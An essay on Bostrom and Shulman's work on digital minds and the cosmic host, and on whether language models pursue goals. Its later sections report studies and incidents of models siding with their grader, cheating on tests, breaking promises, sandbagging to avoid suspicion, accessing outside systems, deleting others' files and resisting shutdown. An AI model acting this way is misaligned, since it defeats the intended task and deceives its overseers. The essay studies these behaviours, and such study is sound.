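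Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways to make a super-beneficiary. Some depend on how little it takes to create and sustain a digital mind, which needs no house or food and which its owner can copy in moments. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Other ways depend on the quality of experience. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, whereas no single meal or mating benefits it nearly as much, so natural selection would tend to make the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. A designed mind might enjoy pleasures as intense as the worst torments. And if well-being consists in getting what one wants, a machine whose only desire was that at least fourteen stars exist would already be satisfied. That last example may be a better reason to doubt the theory of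 well-being than to believe the machine is well off, but the nine routes rely on different theories, and Shulman and Bostrom need only one route to work.

A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that Bostrom and Shulman blur the difference between one mind that outweighs a person and many minds that do so only together. Copying a mind produces more minds, but doesn't make any of them better at turning resources into happiness. The objection is correct about their list, which starts with copying. It matters less for their conclusion, because each copy might have as strong a claim to go on living as a person does.

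People who reject utilitarianism would face the problem too. Many countries might respond to mass unemployment with a basic income for everyone. If a million digital minds qualified for it and doubled in number every month, they would match the human population after about 13 months, and after 20 months people would receive less than 1 per cent of the money. The digital minds would also have nearly all the votes. Governments could restrict copying, though most people would consider a similar restriction on human reproduction a violation of their liberty. Shulman and Bostrom reply that if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, societies would restrict that too.

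They propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of resources and people get the remaining 0.01 per cent. Someone who cares only about total well-being would lose almost nothing. People might also lose little, because extra wealth matters less to those who already have a lot. Suppose every tenfold rise in wealth improves people's lives by the same amount, and digital minds make the world 10³⁰ times richer. A 0.01 per cent share would leave people 10²⁶ times richer than today, and they would get 26/30, or about 87 per cent, of the benefit of keeping everything.

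The bargain would be hard to maintain once people are a tiny minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it. They acknowledge that this looks like engineering consent, but reply that programmers have to give a machine some preferences, whereas parents can leave a child's preferences to nature. But the same reply would justify building a class of contented servants, and in their next paper they warned that engineered consent does not reliably protect an AI's interests.

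### Advice for present systems

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) is a long list of tentative claims. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a computer could be conscious if it ran the right kind of processes, whatever its parts are made of. They hold that two beings that work in the same way and have the same experiences therefore have the same moral status, even if one is a machine. They wrote the first draft in 2020, so ChatGPT can't have prompted it, and the language model they discuss is GPT-3.

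They think it is not obvious whether present AI systems have any degree of consciousness. They consider it easier to show that some have preferences, at least in the sense that they act to bring about certain outcomes. If an agent learned by reward and controlled a virtual body, and damage to that body lowered its reward, it could learn to protect an injured limb and look for virtual painkillers, which scientists count as signs of pain in animals. They acknowledge that the agent might do all this without feeling anything.

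Developers' usual training methods would be "extremely unethical if used on humans", they write, because nobody asks for consent and developers routinely delete and replace the systems. They recommend that:

- researchers study whether current systems have moral status and how to protect their interests cheaply
- some developer change a real system out of concern for its welfare, even on questionable philosophical grounds, to set a precedent
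- companies store enough information to reconstruct their most advanced AIs later, perhaps at 0.1 per cent of the cost of running them
- the largest AI organisations make somebody responsible for the interests of digital minds
- campaigners hold off from demanding regulation while so little is known.

The storage proposal is clever because it lets people put off deciding whether a system matters morally until they know more. If a deleted system turns out to have mattered, somebody can revive it and give it a better life. But storage doesn't help a system that suffers while it is running, and a thief could steal any archive.

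Anthropic now has somebody in the role they described, Kyle Fish, whom 80,000 Hours calls the company's first model welfare officer. Their description of AI is more out of date than their advice. They thought the systems of the time were capable of only narrow or rudimentary planning, self-reflection and complex thought, and expected no serious regulation until there were almost human-like personal assistants. Such assistants now exist, and the best models complete about half of the tasks that take people 12 hours. On theories that base moral status on mental abilities, the case for these models is stronger than it was for GPT-3. On his website, Bostrom says it is "becoming urgent" to work out terms for living with AIs that have moral status and political rights.

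### What a language model's word is worth

In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, published conversations in which the company's chatbot LaMDA described itself as conscious and said it was afraid of being turned off. The Spectator interviewed Bostrom about the case in *'How can we be certain a machine isn't conscious?'* (2022), a few months before ChatGPT's release. In 2023 he told the New York Times, in remarks that Futurism quotes, that saying language models were "simply regurgitating text" did not do them justice. He saw glimpses of creativity and understanding in them, and thought they might soon conceive of themselves as persisting through time. He said an AI that showed signs of sentience "plausibly would have some degree of moral status".

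It is hard to say what would count as a sign of consciousness. People judge one another's feelings largely by what they say, but LaMDA learned from the writing of conscious people who fear death, so it might well have written the same sentences even if it felt nothing. Someone might start by giving a chatbot a 10 per cent chance of being conscious. If a conscious chatbot would claim to be conscious 95 per cent of the time and an unconscious one 90 per cent of the time, hearing the claim should raise the estimate only to about 10.5 per cent. A denial is little better evidence if the developer has trained the model to give one.

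Bostrom and Shulman also warn against the opposite mistake. An AI that manages spreadsheets might have the same inner workings as a sentient animal, but people would overlook it because it has no face and doesn't converse. Their warning suggests examining how systems work rather than how they talk, but researchers don't agree on what to look for.

In May 2026 Bostrom returned to digital minds on the Atlantic Re:think podcast, where he also discussed how to build trust with an AI that may be misaligned and whether people should say "please" and "thank you" to it.

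### The cosmic host

The papers on digital minds discuss how people should treat these newcomers. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) considers the possibility that humanity is itself a newcomer. By the "cosmic host" he means the beings, whatever they are, whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. They could be advanced civilisations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation or a god. Bostrom introduced the idea in a 2022 manuscript on ethics, and the 2024 paper is still a draft in outline form.

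Bostrom thinks a cosmic host probably exists, because it could exist in several ways. If the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many civilisations, some of them extremely advanced. Some theories in physics imply that there are many universes. Several religions describe a being powerful enough to qualify. He also counts superintelligences that humanity may build in future, though it is hard to see why people should defer to those in advance.

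People may also be living in a simulation. According to the simulation argument, which Bostrom published in 2003, at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably die out before it can run detailed simulations of its own history, civilisations that could run them almost never do, or people are almost certainly in one now. If *p* is the share of civilisations like ours that go on to run such simulations, and *N* is the average number that each of those runs, the share of histories that are simulated is

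*pN* / (*pN* + 1).

If only one civilisation in a thousand ran simulations, but each of those ran a million, 99.9 per cent of histories would be simulated. The share is small only if *pN* is small, which means that one of the first two possibilities is true. Like Bostrom's worry about mind crime, the argument assumes that simulated people would be conscious.

Much of the host might be too far away ever to reach Earth or send it a message. Bostrom thinks it could still influence what people do here, which depends on the idea that agents can cooperate without ever meeting. For example, two copies of a program might be in separate rooms, each able to give up one unit of value so that the other gains three. Neither can affect the other's choice, but they will choose alike because they reason identically. Each can therefore expect to end up two units ahead if it gives and no better off if it doesn't.

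In a large enough universe, some distant civilisations probably reason much as people do. Let *c* be the cost of helping them, *b* the benefit of being helped, and Δ the amount by which a decision to help raises the probability that they have decided the same. Helping pays if

*b*Δ > *c*.

With the numbers above, Δ has to be more than a third. Philosophers call this evidential cooperation in large worlds. It is controversial because the decision on Earth is only evidence of what the others do, not a cause of it. Anyone who thinks only the effects of a choice should count will say that helping wastes a unit.

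Bostrom describes something closer to what others call acausal trade, in which each side predicts how the other would behave and bases its own conduct on that prediction. In places it controls, for instance, a host might look after beings that people care about, provided it predicts that people will respect its wishes elsewhere.

Arrangements like these could produce cosmic norms, as dealings between people produce human ones. Members of the host might also come to want similar things, perhaps because advanced societies with good AI advisers tend to converge. Bostrom thinks people would have a prudential reason to respect such norms if the host can affect their interests, now or later. He also gives moral reasons. The norms might be part of what morality is. The host, being far wiser, might be a better judge of right and wrong. Or people might owe the host some consideration, just as a passenger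 in a sleeping compartment should leave the window open if everyone else wants it open, even if he is strong enough to shut it.

Bostrom concludes that any superintelligence people build should be a good cosmic citizen. It would cooperate, respect the cosmic host's preferences and contribute to the common good. It could keep some resources for its own purposes, but it would not insist on deciding how much its wishes count.

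Bostrom suspects that the host would like people to build a superintelligence. A superintelligence could work out what the norms require much better than people can, and follow them across a large region of space. If it fully shared the host's aims, it would shut itself down once it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist. So the host would probably dislike delays that raised the chance that nobody ever built one. Bostrom's timing argument against long delays is based on the interests of people now alive, whereas this argument would apply even if none of them stood to gain.

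### Unknown wishes and rival hosts

*What can we say about the cosmic host*, an online critique from March 2026, calls Bostrom's humility sensible but "practically weak", because people can't follow norms without knowing what they are. It breaks his argument into five assumptions: that advanced minds are rational, that some can coordinate, that they have stable preferences about the wider cosmos, that these preferences give others reasons to act, and that a superintelligence could discover them. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be only 33 per cent. Advanced civilisations might also have no interest in Earth. They might be hiding, or lying dormant for billions of years until a colder universe makes computing more efficient.

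Bostrom concedes that people know little about what the cosmic host's norms require. He suggests imagining how a dispute would look to a disinterested observer, or to a species with a different evolutionary past, and keeping resources and options open until more is known. He expects a superintelligence to be better at working this out. But early experiments in the critique found that language models kept returning to a human-centred view even when given a written constitution that favoured other views, which isn't surprising since they learned from human writing. The results don't show how a superintelligence would reason, but they are a discouraging sign if it is supposed to reason beyond its makers' outlook.

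The incentives from rival hosts could also cancel out. If one host would reward humanity for an action and another, equally likely, would punish humanity just as much for it, people have no prudential reason to take or avoid that action. Bostrom answers that rivals can still favour a common rule, as two countries at war may both wish for an arbiter strong enough to stop them. This is plausible for a general rule such as being cooperative, but not for much beyond that. His appendix shows how easily conclusions about a host's preferences can reverse. Human goals are fairly modest, since most people would choose one galaxy for certain over a 1 per cent chance of a hundred, so a host might want people to align AI with human values rather than create an AI with more expansive goals. But if failures of alignment nearly always produce AIs with the same goal, and the host consists mostly of such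 AIs, it might prefer that humanity also fail to align its AI.

The argument also resembles Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century case for believing in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Bostrom illustrated the weakness of such reasoning in "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), in which a mugger with no weapon talks Pascal out of his wallet by promising an enormous reward. His paper on the host contains an implicit defence, since he considers a host probable. For that defence to work, it must also be probable that the host cares what people do and that they can tell what it would prefer. If they can't, even certainty that it exists would give them no guidance.

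His other defence is that he doesn't tell people to chase the largest expected reward. He thinks a "hard maximizing mindset" might itself be the wrong attitude to bring to the host. That avoids the wager, but his case then rests mostly on moral reasons, which power alone doesn't supply. The critique points out that a rule that holds only because a stronger party can impose it is domination, not a norm. And if the host is simulating our world, its members have put billions of conscious people through war and disease, which looks very like the mind crime Bostrom condemned in 2014. It would be odd to treat them as moral authorities without knowing their reasons.

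Cannon (2024), in *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation*, welcomes the resemblance to religion and treats the host as effectively God. Cannon, a transhumanist who argues that God exists, says it is incoherent to trust in a superhuman future for humanity while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. This argument might persuade an optimist about humanity's future that a host exists, but it would not show what the host wants.

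### Beyond control

The central problem in *Superintelligence* was control, or how people could stop a superintelligence from acting against their wishes. Bostrom still wants control, but his later papers add duties to AIs that can conflict with it. Developers who confine an AI, deceive it during tests and delete it when it fails may be acting prudently but still wronging it. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society may have to restrict misaligned AIs and watch them closely. They add that society may owe those AIs compensation once the danger has passed, which is another reason to store copies of them. An AI that expected compensation would have less reason to resist, but it would have to trust people to keep a promise it couldn't enforce.

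Protecting digital minds could also mean more control over people. Anyone with a powerful enough computer might create and torment such minds in private, so Bostrom and Shulman want society to be able to inspect privately owned machines. They suggest the inspector could itself be a digital mind that would report any crime and then erase its memory of everything else it saw.

Building a superintelligence that did exactly what people wanted would solve the control problem Bostrom described in 2014, but it could still be a bad cosmic citizen if people wanted to take everything within reach. Designing one that also respected a cosmic host's preferences would be harder than the problem Russell works on. Russell wants machines to defer to human preferences that nobody can fully write down, but the machines can learn about those preferences by watching people. They can't yet learn a cosmic host's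 preferences this way, because nobody has observed one acting. Bostrom says the paper leaves out many considerations and isn't a final verdict on what to do.

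## Do language models bear out the picture of AI as a goal-seeking agent?

Bostrom's cosmic citizen, Russell's coffee-fetching robot and the AI that takes over the world in Ord's book all have goals and act on them. It is still unclear how far language models do the same. Some people think the models have weakened the books' case, because they understand what people mean, have absorbed human norms and don't need a goal that lasts beyond a conversation. Others think the models have proved the books right, because developers have gone back to reinforcement learning and now sell agents that sometimes break rules to finish a job.

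People in this dispute often conflate three claims. The first is that a model pursues a goal within a task, such as getting a program to pass its tests. The second is that it keeps the same goal from one task to the next. The third and boldest is that it seeks power, because power helps with almost any goal. The earlier claims can be true without the later ones. A model that cheats on a programming test might have no goal once the test is over, and a model with a lasting goal of pleasing its users might never seek power.

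### Whether machines take people literally

In a story by Yudkowsky, someone asks a genie to get their mother out of a burning building, and the genie throws her out. In 2017 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, used the example of the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse tells the broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, which Soares called "pretty realistic" for a fictional AI. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 generally does what people intend, even when they word it badly.

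MIRI's researchers had worried about how to give a machine a function that measures how good any outcome is, as people would judge it. They expected this to be hard because people value so many things. Barnett observed that anyone can now describe an outcome to GPT-4, ask how good it is, and get about as sensible an answer as an average person would give. In principle, developers could use those answers as the function. He claimed only that GPT-4 makes its knowledge available on request, not that it cares about good outcomes. Even this goes beyond understanding people, because a machine that merely understood them might lie to them or say nothing.

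The usual reply is that any superintelligence would understand human values, and the hard part was always making it care about them. Barnett answers that the MIRI essay behind this reply describes a genie that cares too much about the goal its makers wrote down and pursues it exactly, so writing down the right goal was part of the problem.

The books support both sides. In *Superintelligence*, an AI with the goal of making people happy puts electrodes in their brains. Bostrom grants that it "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", so his argument doesn't depend on the AI misunderstanding people. But he also sees a serious obstacle in defining happiness in code, since programming languages have no term for it. Ord's book raised both problems too. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark divided the problem into getting machines to learn human goals, adopt them and keep them, and language models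 have made great progress on the learning. Russell's King Midas example has held up worst as a story about instructions, because a chatbot with the power to grant Midas's wish would probably ask whether he wanted his food to turn to gold too.

Some early readers of *Superintelligence* had anticipated this. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, disputed that ethical behaviour is especially hard to build into a machine. In *Superintelligence 12*, the notes and comments of a 2014 online reading group, one reader proposed telling an AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone. The reader argued that there was no reason to think the AI could understand "make ten paperclips" if it couldn't understand "without killing".

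On a natural reading of Bostrom's book, programmers set an AI's goal before the AI understands ordinary language, and by the time it does, it is too powerful to correct. Today's language models understand ordinary language while people can still retrain them. Barnett quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI as conceding that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted such skill with language so early.

Two difficulties remain. First, a judge as good as an average person may not be good enough for an agent that searches hard for plans the judge will approve. A judge that wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000 will almost certainly stop an agent that tries only one, but it will approve about ten from an agent that tries 10,000. Second, developers still write literal objectives when they train models by reward. If a developer rewards a model whenever its program passes certain tests, a program that doesn't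 work can still earn the reward, even if the model can accurately describe what the developer wanted.

### The optimists' case

In late 2023 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's essay "AI is easy to control" put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 per cent, which they called "a tail risk worth considering" (quoted in Byrnes 2023, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*). They argued mainly that people have much better methods for controlling AI than for controlling one another. Parents can reward a child but can't rewire the child's brain, whereas developers can read every number in a network, adjust the numbers directly after each example, and repeat an experiment on as many copies as they like. Belrose and Pope thought that such training would tend to remove any secret plot from the network, because the capacity it took up would be more useful for other things.

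Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic, objected that a person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it. Belrose replied that the argument applies to any AI that developers can adjust from the inside, whether or not it resembles a language model. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* objects more simply that there is a "huge gap" between having a network's numbers and understanding what goes on inside it.

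Belrose and Pope are right that developers can change a model's behaviour faster than any school can change a child's. But training adjusts the model according to a score. Another critic imagined a model that knew its trainers had a thumbs-up button, which they pressed exactly when they were happy. The model might come to value either their happiness or the button. It would get the same score in both cases, so training would not correct a model that valued the button.

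### Siding with the grader

In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a way to tell such models apart. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automatic process that scores the model's work. Ordinary tests don't reveal reward-seeking, because a model that aims to help users and one that aims for a high score will both write good code.

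So they changed what the models believed by training one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then compared how the two behaved. The documents never described an AI acting on these preferences, so the copies had no example to imitate. Putting the preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might have recognised that it was being tested.

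The researchers applied this to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a single run of reinforcement learning, without safety training. The style questions were harmless, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 programming tests, later snapshots sided with the grader more often than earlier ones, whether the conflict was with users, OpenAI's leadership or an imaginary EU law. When the conflict did not involve the grader, the snapshots' choices changed much less.

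They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot | 40% | 24% |
| Late snapshot | 87% | 9% |

For the style tests Højmark and colleagues measured such gaps in log-odds, which keeps rates near 0 or 100 per cent from hiding a large effect. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two rates in a row, the gap is

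Δ = log(*r*₁/(1 − *r*₁)) − log(*r*₂/(1 − *r*₂)).

By this measure it grows from about 0.7 in the early snapshot to 4.2 in the late one. The late snapshot broke the promise about as often before it learned from any of the documents, so they had not taught it to lie. It became honest when it believed honesty would score well.

This is good evidence that reward can teach a model to serve its grader, though it comes from one training run and short programming tasks, and OpenAI's released models also get safety training. The invented documents might have changed the models in other ways, but the method passed a useful check on two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat by editing the tests. In one, the gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the same model without that training. In the other, it was 15 points, compared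 with 2.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) helps to explain how this can happen when nobody sets out to reward it. The paper borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let *z* be 1 for attempts that show some trait and 0 for the rest, and let *w* be the weight that training gives each attempt. The share of attempts with the trait then changes by

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*.

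Suppose a model works out what the grader is checking in half its attempts, and succeeds in 60 per cent of those but only 40 per cent of the others. If training reinforces every success equally, the share of attempts in which the model works out the check rises from 50 to 60 per cent in one round. In the paper's toy experiment, a trait that had no effect on reward still spread when it tended to accompany good actions, but it could spread only if some attempts showed it at the start.

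A model can work out what the grader rewards in almost any test, whereas a trick that exploits a flaw in one test works only there. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tests, including reward-seeking. If they are right, developers can't rely on variety alone to teach a model what they really want.

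### Goals within a task

In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute gave five leading models hacking exercises with clear rules, and all five cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them would not admit to it when asked. According to the Chinese site ifeng, the rate of cheating ranged from 7.8 per cent of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. Models searched the internet for answers and attacked systems outside the exercise. One exercise was impossible because of a configuration error, and a model kept trying until its attempts to reach outside services set off a security alarm.

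Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. The security company Dreadnode tried three versions of its instructions on 22 models and 23 hacking tasks. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, reports that the strictest version, which listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Four models cheated more after a warning. Cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test system itself, which a mere habit of searching the web would not have produced. Unlike Sydney, which mostly repeated itself, these models found other ways to reach the same goal.

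The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety company Gray Swan launched in December, covers more ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated every variant five times. It counted cases where a model tampered with the scorer, crossed a forbidden boundary or reached a goal in a way that defeated its purpose. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

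When Gray Swan tested 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8 per cent of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds figures of 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two months before the GPT-6.2 Astra result, in September, OpenAI had abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it misreported its own work. So reinforcement learning doesn't force a model to cheat often, and some of the most capable models cheat least. These results favour Belrose and Pope, unless a model scores well because it can tell it is being tested, the ability that worries Bostrom. There is some reason for concern, because Højmark and colleagues show that when GPT-5.5 had to choose between grader and user, it recognised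 the choice as a test and picked the user's style.

Models have also broken rules outside the laboratory. InternetUA reports that the OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face in July were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. In October Anthropic reported that Claude, during tests and internal use, had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. In most cases it had bypassed a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders.

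The evidence that models pursue goals within a task is therefore strong. Some of the cheating, perhaps including the deleted file, may be carelessness or a narrow habit. But neither explains a case that Højmark and colleagues cite from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. The model obtained a test's answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This behaviour involves a goal, a plan and some idea of what other people will think.

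### Goals that outlast a task

In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the view that a model which cheats on small tasks will behave worse when more is at stake. This assumes that something in the model carries over from one task to the next. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this assumption in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem that included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade the tricks that would pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the fault.

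| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, which the team's record marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had checked the code and nearly always rejected it | 34% |
| A new problem, later in a conversation that had included an accepted cheat | 70% |
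| A new problem, with only written notes from an agent that had seen an accepted cheat | 39% |
| A new problem, after a first problem with an empty record | 32% |

The same model, with the same instructions, could be honest or dishonest depending on what its teammates had done. Many agents said they copied the cheat because the record showed it had been accepted. An agent that cared above all about its score shouldn't need its teammates' approval. Vaid compares the agents to people, who break rules more readily after seeing others get away with it. This fits Russell's fear about imitation, except that the models seem to have copied human conformity rather than human ambition.

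The agents may also have learned how to pass the faulty test from the teammate's code, since no honest solution would pass it. That would explain why some copied a cheat even after the reviewer had rejected it. In either case, what the agents had seen mattered more than any fixed aim. The effect nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only notes. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

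Models do have some stable traits. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But a trait is not necessarily a goal, and traits may depend on the setting. Vaid cites another study from 2026 in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Reward-seeking is the best candidate for a lasting goal in language models. Højmark and colleagues found it in several kinds of test, and it increased with training. They also cite research in which models that had learned to cheat in training behaved worse on unrelated prompts. But what the grader rewards differs from task to task, so a model could seek reward for years without working towards any one outcome. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that value approval for its own sake from models that seek approval to protect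 another aim, for example by avoiding changes to their goals. The second kind could carry out Bostrom's treacherous turn. The researchers' method can't tell the two kinds apart, because both do what they think the grader rewards.

Role-play could also make a model appear to have a lasting goal. Language models have read many stories about machines that deceive their makers and escape, and a test in which an agent finds a secret password may resemble the opening of one. Britain's AI Security Institute cautions that cheating doesn't imply that a model intends to deceive as a person would. If a model is playing a role, describing the situation differently should change its behaviour, as Dreadnode's warnings often did. Such a change should have less effect on a model trained to cheat on thousands of tasks. Most real cases probably involve both role-play and training, because reward can strengthen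 a role the model first learned from text.

This explanation is only partly reassuring, because a break-in does the same damage whether the intruder is sincere or acting. It does suggest that the behaviour should stop when the context changes. The evidence for lasting goals is therefore mixed, and it supports a lasting tendency to please the grader, at least in some models, better than it supports an aim that a model keeps from one task to the next.

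### Power as a means to an end

The psychologist Steven Pinker objected in 2014 that AI pessimists confuse intelligence with a lust for domination. *Superintelligence 12* quotes his remark that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Bostrom agrees, because the remark is close to his orthogonality thesis, but he expects machines to seek power as a means to their goals.

The Hugging Face attack shows this on a small scale, since the break-in was a means of finding test answers. Højmark and colleagues also cite a study by Jeremy Schlatter and others, which found that unfinished tasks led some leading models to resist shutdown. This fits Russell's coffee-fetching robot better than it fits an imitated fear of death, though a role-playing model might also imitate the robot.

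In these cases the models took what they needed for their task. Bostrom's theory predicts that an agent will also gather money, computing power or influence because they are likely to be useful later. None of the experiments described here shows a model doing that, and few would have detected it. A better test would give agents access to resources their task didn't require and measure whether they kept any.

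User reports offer tentative support for the same conclusion. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public complaints about AI agents, which an AI model sorted into overlapping categories. The model labelled 43.4 per cent of them as overeagerness and 6.6 per cent as unauthorised access. Only 24 complaints, or 0.7 per cent, involved an agent modifying itself. But users notice a deleted folder more easily than a hidden copy of a program, so the low figure is weak evidence that such behaviour is rare.

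The evidence for general power-seeking is thus much weaker than the evidence for goals within a task. The gap may narrow as tasks get longer, even if models never acquire a goal that outlasts a task. An agent with three months to make a company profitable has a reason to stay switched on, keep its passwords and build up funds throughout that time. If the best agents' 50 per cent time horizon keeps growing tenfold a year from 12 hours in April 2026, it will reach three months of full-time work, or about 500 hours, before the end of 2027.
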